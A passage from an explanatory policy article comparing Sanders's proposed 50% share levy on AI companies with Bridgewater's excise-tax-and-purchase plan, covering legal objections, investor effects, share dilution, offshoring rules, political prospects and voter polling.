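Bridgewater's plan avoids these problems. A cash tax on AI usage is an ordinary excise tax, like the federal tax on fuel, and the government owes no compensation to owners who voluntarily sell their shares at the market price. A takings question would arise only if Congress forced companies to sell, especially below the market price.

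Under Bridgewater's plan, the government would pay for its shares, so the plan also doesn't need Sanders's moral argument that AI belongs to everyone because developers built it on humanity's collective knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy objects that this argument would justify confiscating almost anything, since every house and refrigerator depends on earlier discoveries. It says writers whose work AI companies used illegally should sue for damages.

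### Would a levy drive investors away?

Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* warns that a government that has taken shares once might do so again, and that investors might leave before it does. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that a levy would probably reduce investment and might delay some AI development. They consider these effects small compared with the harm AI is doing, and expect enthusiasm for AI to continue despite the levy. But they were considering a minority stake, and investors would probably react much more strongly to losing half.

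Part of Sanders's levy would continue, although he describes it as a one-time tax. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the public an equal number. Suppose a developer is worth $400 billion after the first levy and sells $10 billion of new shares to investors. The company is now worth $410 billion. The public's half is worth $205 billion and the new investors have $10 billion, so the earlier private owners have $195 billion, $5 billion less than before the sale.

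Companies would face the same charge when they paid staff in shares. The charge would give them good reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, or to grow more slowly. If Jensen is right that the laboratories will soon run short of capital, the charge may be the most damaging part of the bill. Congress could exempt shares sold for cash, but the public's stake would then shrink each time a company sold some.

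Analysts quoted by The Center Square say the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad. The bill tries to prevent such moves. After a foreign takeover, the United States would generally still tax an American AI company as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a large part of its business remained in the country. But these rules can't stop people from founding new AI companies abroad.

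Bridgewater's plan would avoid most of this damage. Its tax would lower the return on AI investments by reducing demand, but investors would keep the shares they had paid for, and a company that needed money could sell new shares to the government. However, the plan's purchases may enrich current owners, which a levy would not do. Under either method, the government would still have a conflict of interest because it would regulate companies it profits from.

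### Political prospects

Neither Sanders's bill nor Casar's has become law. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported in June that Sanders's was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the Congress elected in November. Whichever party controls that Congress, Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a share levy or a token tax would need considerable Republican support.

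Trump hasn't committed to a voluntary stake. Asked in late September why the government didn't take shares in AI laboratories as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Stan reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He ruled out nationalising the laboratories. He also said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, so owning shares evidently appeals to him. But he repeated his view that regulation could put AI companies out of business, and he may well think a 35% tax on their products could do the same.

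Some conservatives oppose any government stake. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, criticised both Sanders's bill and the wider idea, though he admitted that the idea appeals to many people, including conservatives (Ma, 2026). In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) clearly prefer wider private ownership to government ownership. Such critics might find individual accounts easier to accept than a state fund, but they would probably still object to the tax that would pay for the accounts.

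The industry's support is narrower than Sanders suggests. His bill names OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund, but the Musk proposal it quotes is for government cheques, not a fund. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 June that Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to own part of AI companies but couldn't support 50%. Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund, but according to Stan, both Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a government stake in the company.

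Voters seem keener. In a June 2026 survey by the research firm Verasight, nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, Diamant reported in July. Support was still 64% when respondents were told that Sanders backed the idea. Diamant's article gives neither the exact question nor the number of people surveyed, and support might fall if a question mentioned possible losses in retirement accounts. In the same survey, 81% favoured letting the government block AI systems it considers too risky, so respondents were inclined to be strict with the industry. The result is weak evidence of how voters would view Bridgewater's plan, which would require them to accept higher prices for AI.

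A small voluntary stake is probably the most likely of these plans to happen first. The government got its shares in Intel without a new law, and it could accept a gift of AI shares more easily than Congress could agree on a new tax. But Congress would still have to act before the government could give the shares, or the money they earned, to citizens.
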